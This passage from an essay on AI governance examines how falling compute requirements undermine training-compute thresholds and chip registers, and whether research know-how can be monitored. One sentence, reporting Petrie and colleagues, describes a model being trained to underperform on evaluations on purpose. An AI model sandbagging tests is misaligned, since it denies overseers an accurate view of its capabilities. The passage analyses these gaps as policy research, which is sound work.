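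Over time, developers also need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose the amount halves every year, and a government sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP today. In three years, developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and would not have to report it. The unchanged threshold would cover only runs equivalent to at least 8 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

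Halving every year is slower than most estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three that put the halving time between six and eight months, so the compute needed falls to roughly a third each year. In Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a fall to a tenth each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between a half and a fiftieth. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the fastest of these estimates, a fall to about a sixtieth each year.

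| Compute needed after one year | Reduction over three years | FLOP that would then match 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| A half (the example) | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| A third (the three lower estimates) | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| A tenth (Ho's best guess) | 1,000 times | 10^23 |
| A sixtieth (MIRI's estimate) | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Ho's best guess is that by late 2029, 16 H100s could train a model in about six months that matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. MIRI's draft would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If Ho is right, no chip register could cover all the hardware that mattered.

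There are good reasons to doubt that the lower rows of the table would hold in practice. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and cites a critic who thinks one of Ho's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast. Developers also tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to measure progress. Some of the gains come from distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation helps developers catch up with existing models, but a halt would leave them no new, stronger models to learn from.

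Other gains seem to depend on scale. In one experiment that Ho describes, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind current language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern is general, developers with few chips benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest, and a limit on chips stays effective for longer. But the experiment was tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated it at the scale of a frontier model.

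A threshold on training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Adapting a finished model to a new task typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in its main training, according to Ansari. Users can also get better answers from many models by running them longer on a problem, which adds nothing to the training total.

Governments could lower their thresholds every year, but they would have to guess the right rate, and lower thresholds would cover more harmless work. Ansari expects that governments will eventually have to test the models directly. Metering hardware could certify a model's test results without revealing the model. But Petrie and colleagues note that a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose, and that making tests robust against this is a very difficult open problem. The hardware may also arrive late. If the compute needed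 falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about a four-hundredth of today's level in five and a half years, the earliest that metering is likely to be widespread.

### Whether research know-how is metis

These gains come from what researchers know, which hardware records don't show. Ho thinks most of them may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers used to train on largely unsorted text from the web. They now filter it, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models for training. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and some companies are better at this than others. Two developers with identical entries in a chip register could therefore produce very different models.

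Some of this knowledge is probably metis, Scott's word for practical skill that is hard to write down as rules. A researcher who has trained several large models may sense that a run is going wrong before any measurement confirms it, or know which promising results from small experiments will disappear in large ones. If many improvements work only at scale, people can learn about them only by working at scale, much as a ship's pilot learns a harbor by bringing ships into it.

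But much of the knowledge that makes training cheaper is already written down. Anyone can read the equations that define the Transformer, and the Covenant and Pluralis teams published papers on how they trained their models. Companies keep other methods secret, but a secret method isn't necessarily hard to write down. If a rival could copy a data recipe from a leaked document, the recipe wasn't metis. Metis usually spreads only when someone who has it changes jobs.

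The planners in Scott's history suppressed metis, the local knowledge that their plans needed. A compute threshold, by contrast, does not rely on researchers' know-how. It fails when that know-how grows, which would give a government that wanted the threshold to last a reason to suppress what researchers know. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would do so deliberately. They would work better against papers and code, which officials can at least identify, than against what researchers have learned from experience.

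Inspectors can learn about this experience only by talking to the people who have it, and both Barnett and MIRI's draft suggest regular interviews. There are so few top researchers that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. Interviews need no new technology, but researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and few governments would let foreign inspectors question the staff of a classified program.

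Interviews would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research, as Barnett warns. The metis Scott describes is held by people, who acquire it slowly, whereas an AI system's research skill would be part of its weights. Anyone with the weights could copy that skill in minutes, even if it were hard to write down as rules.
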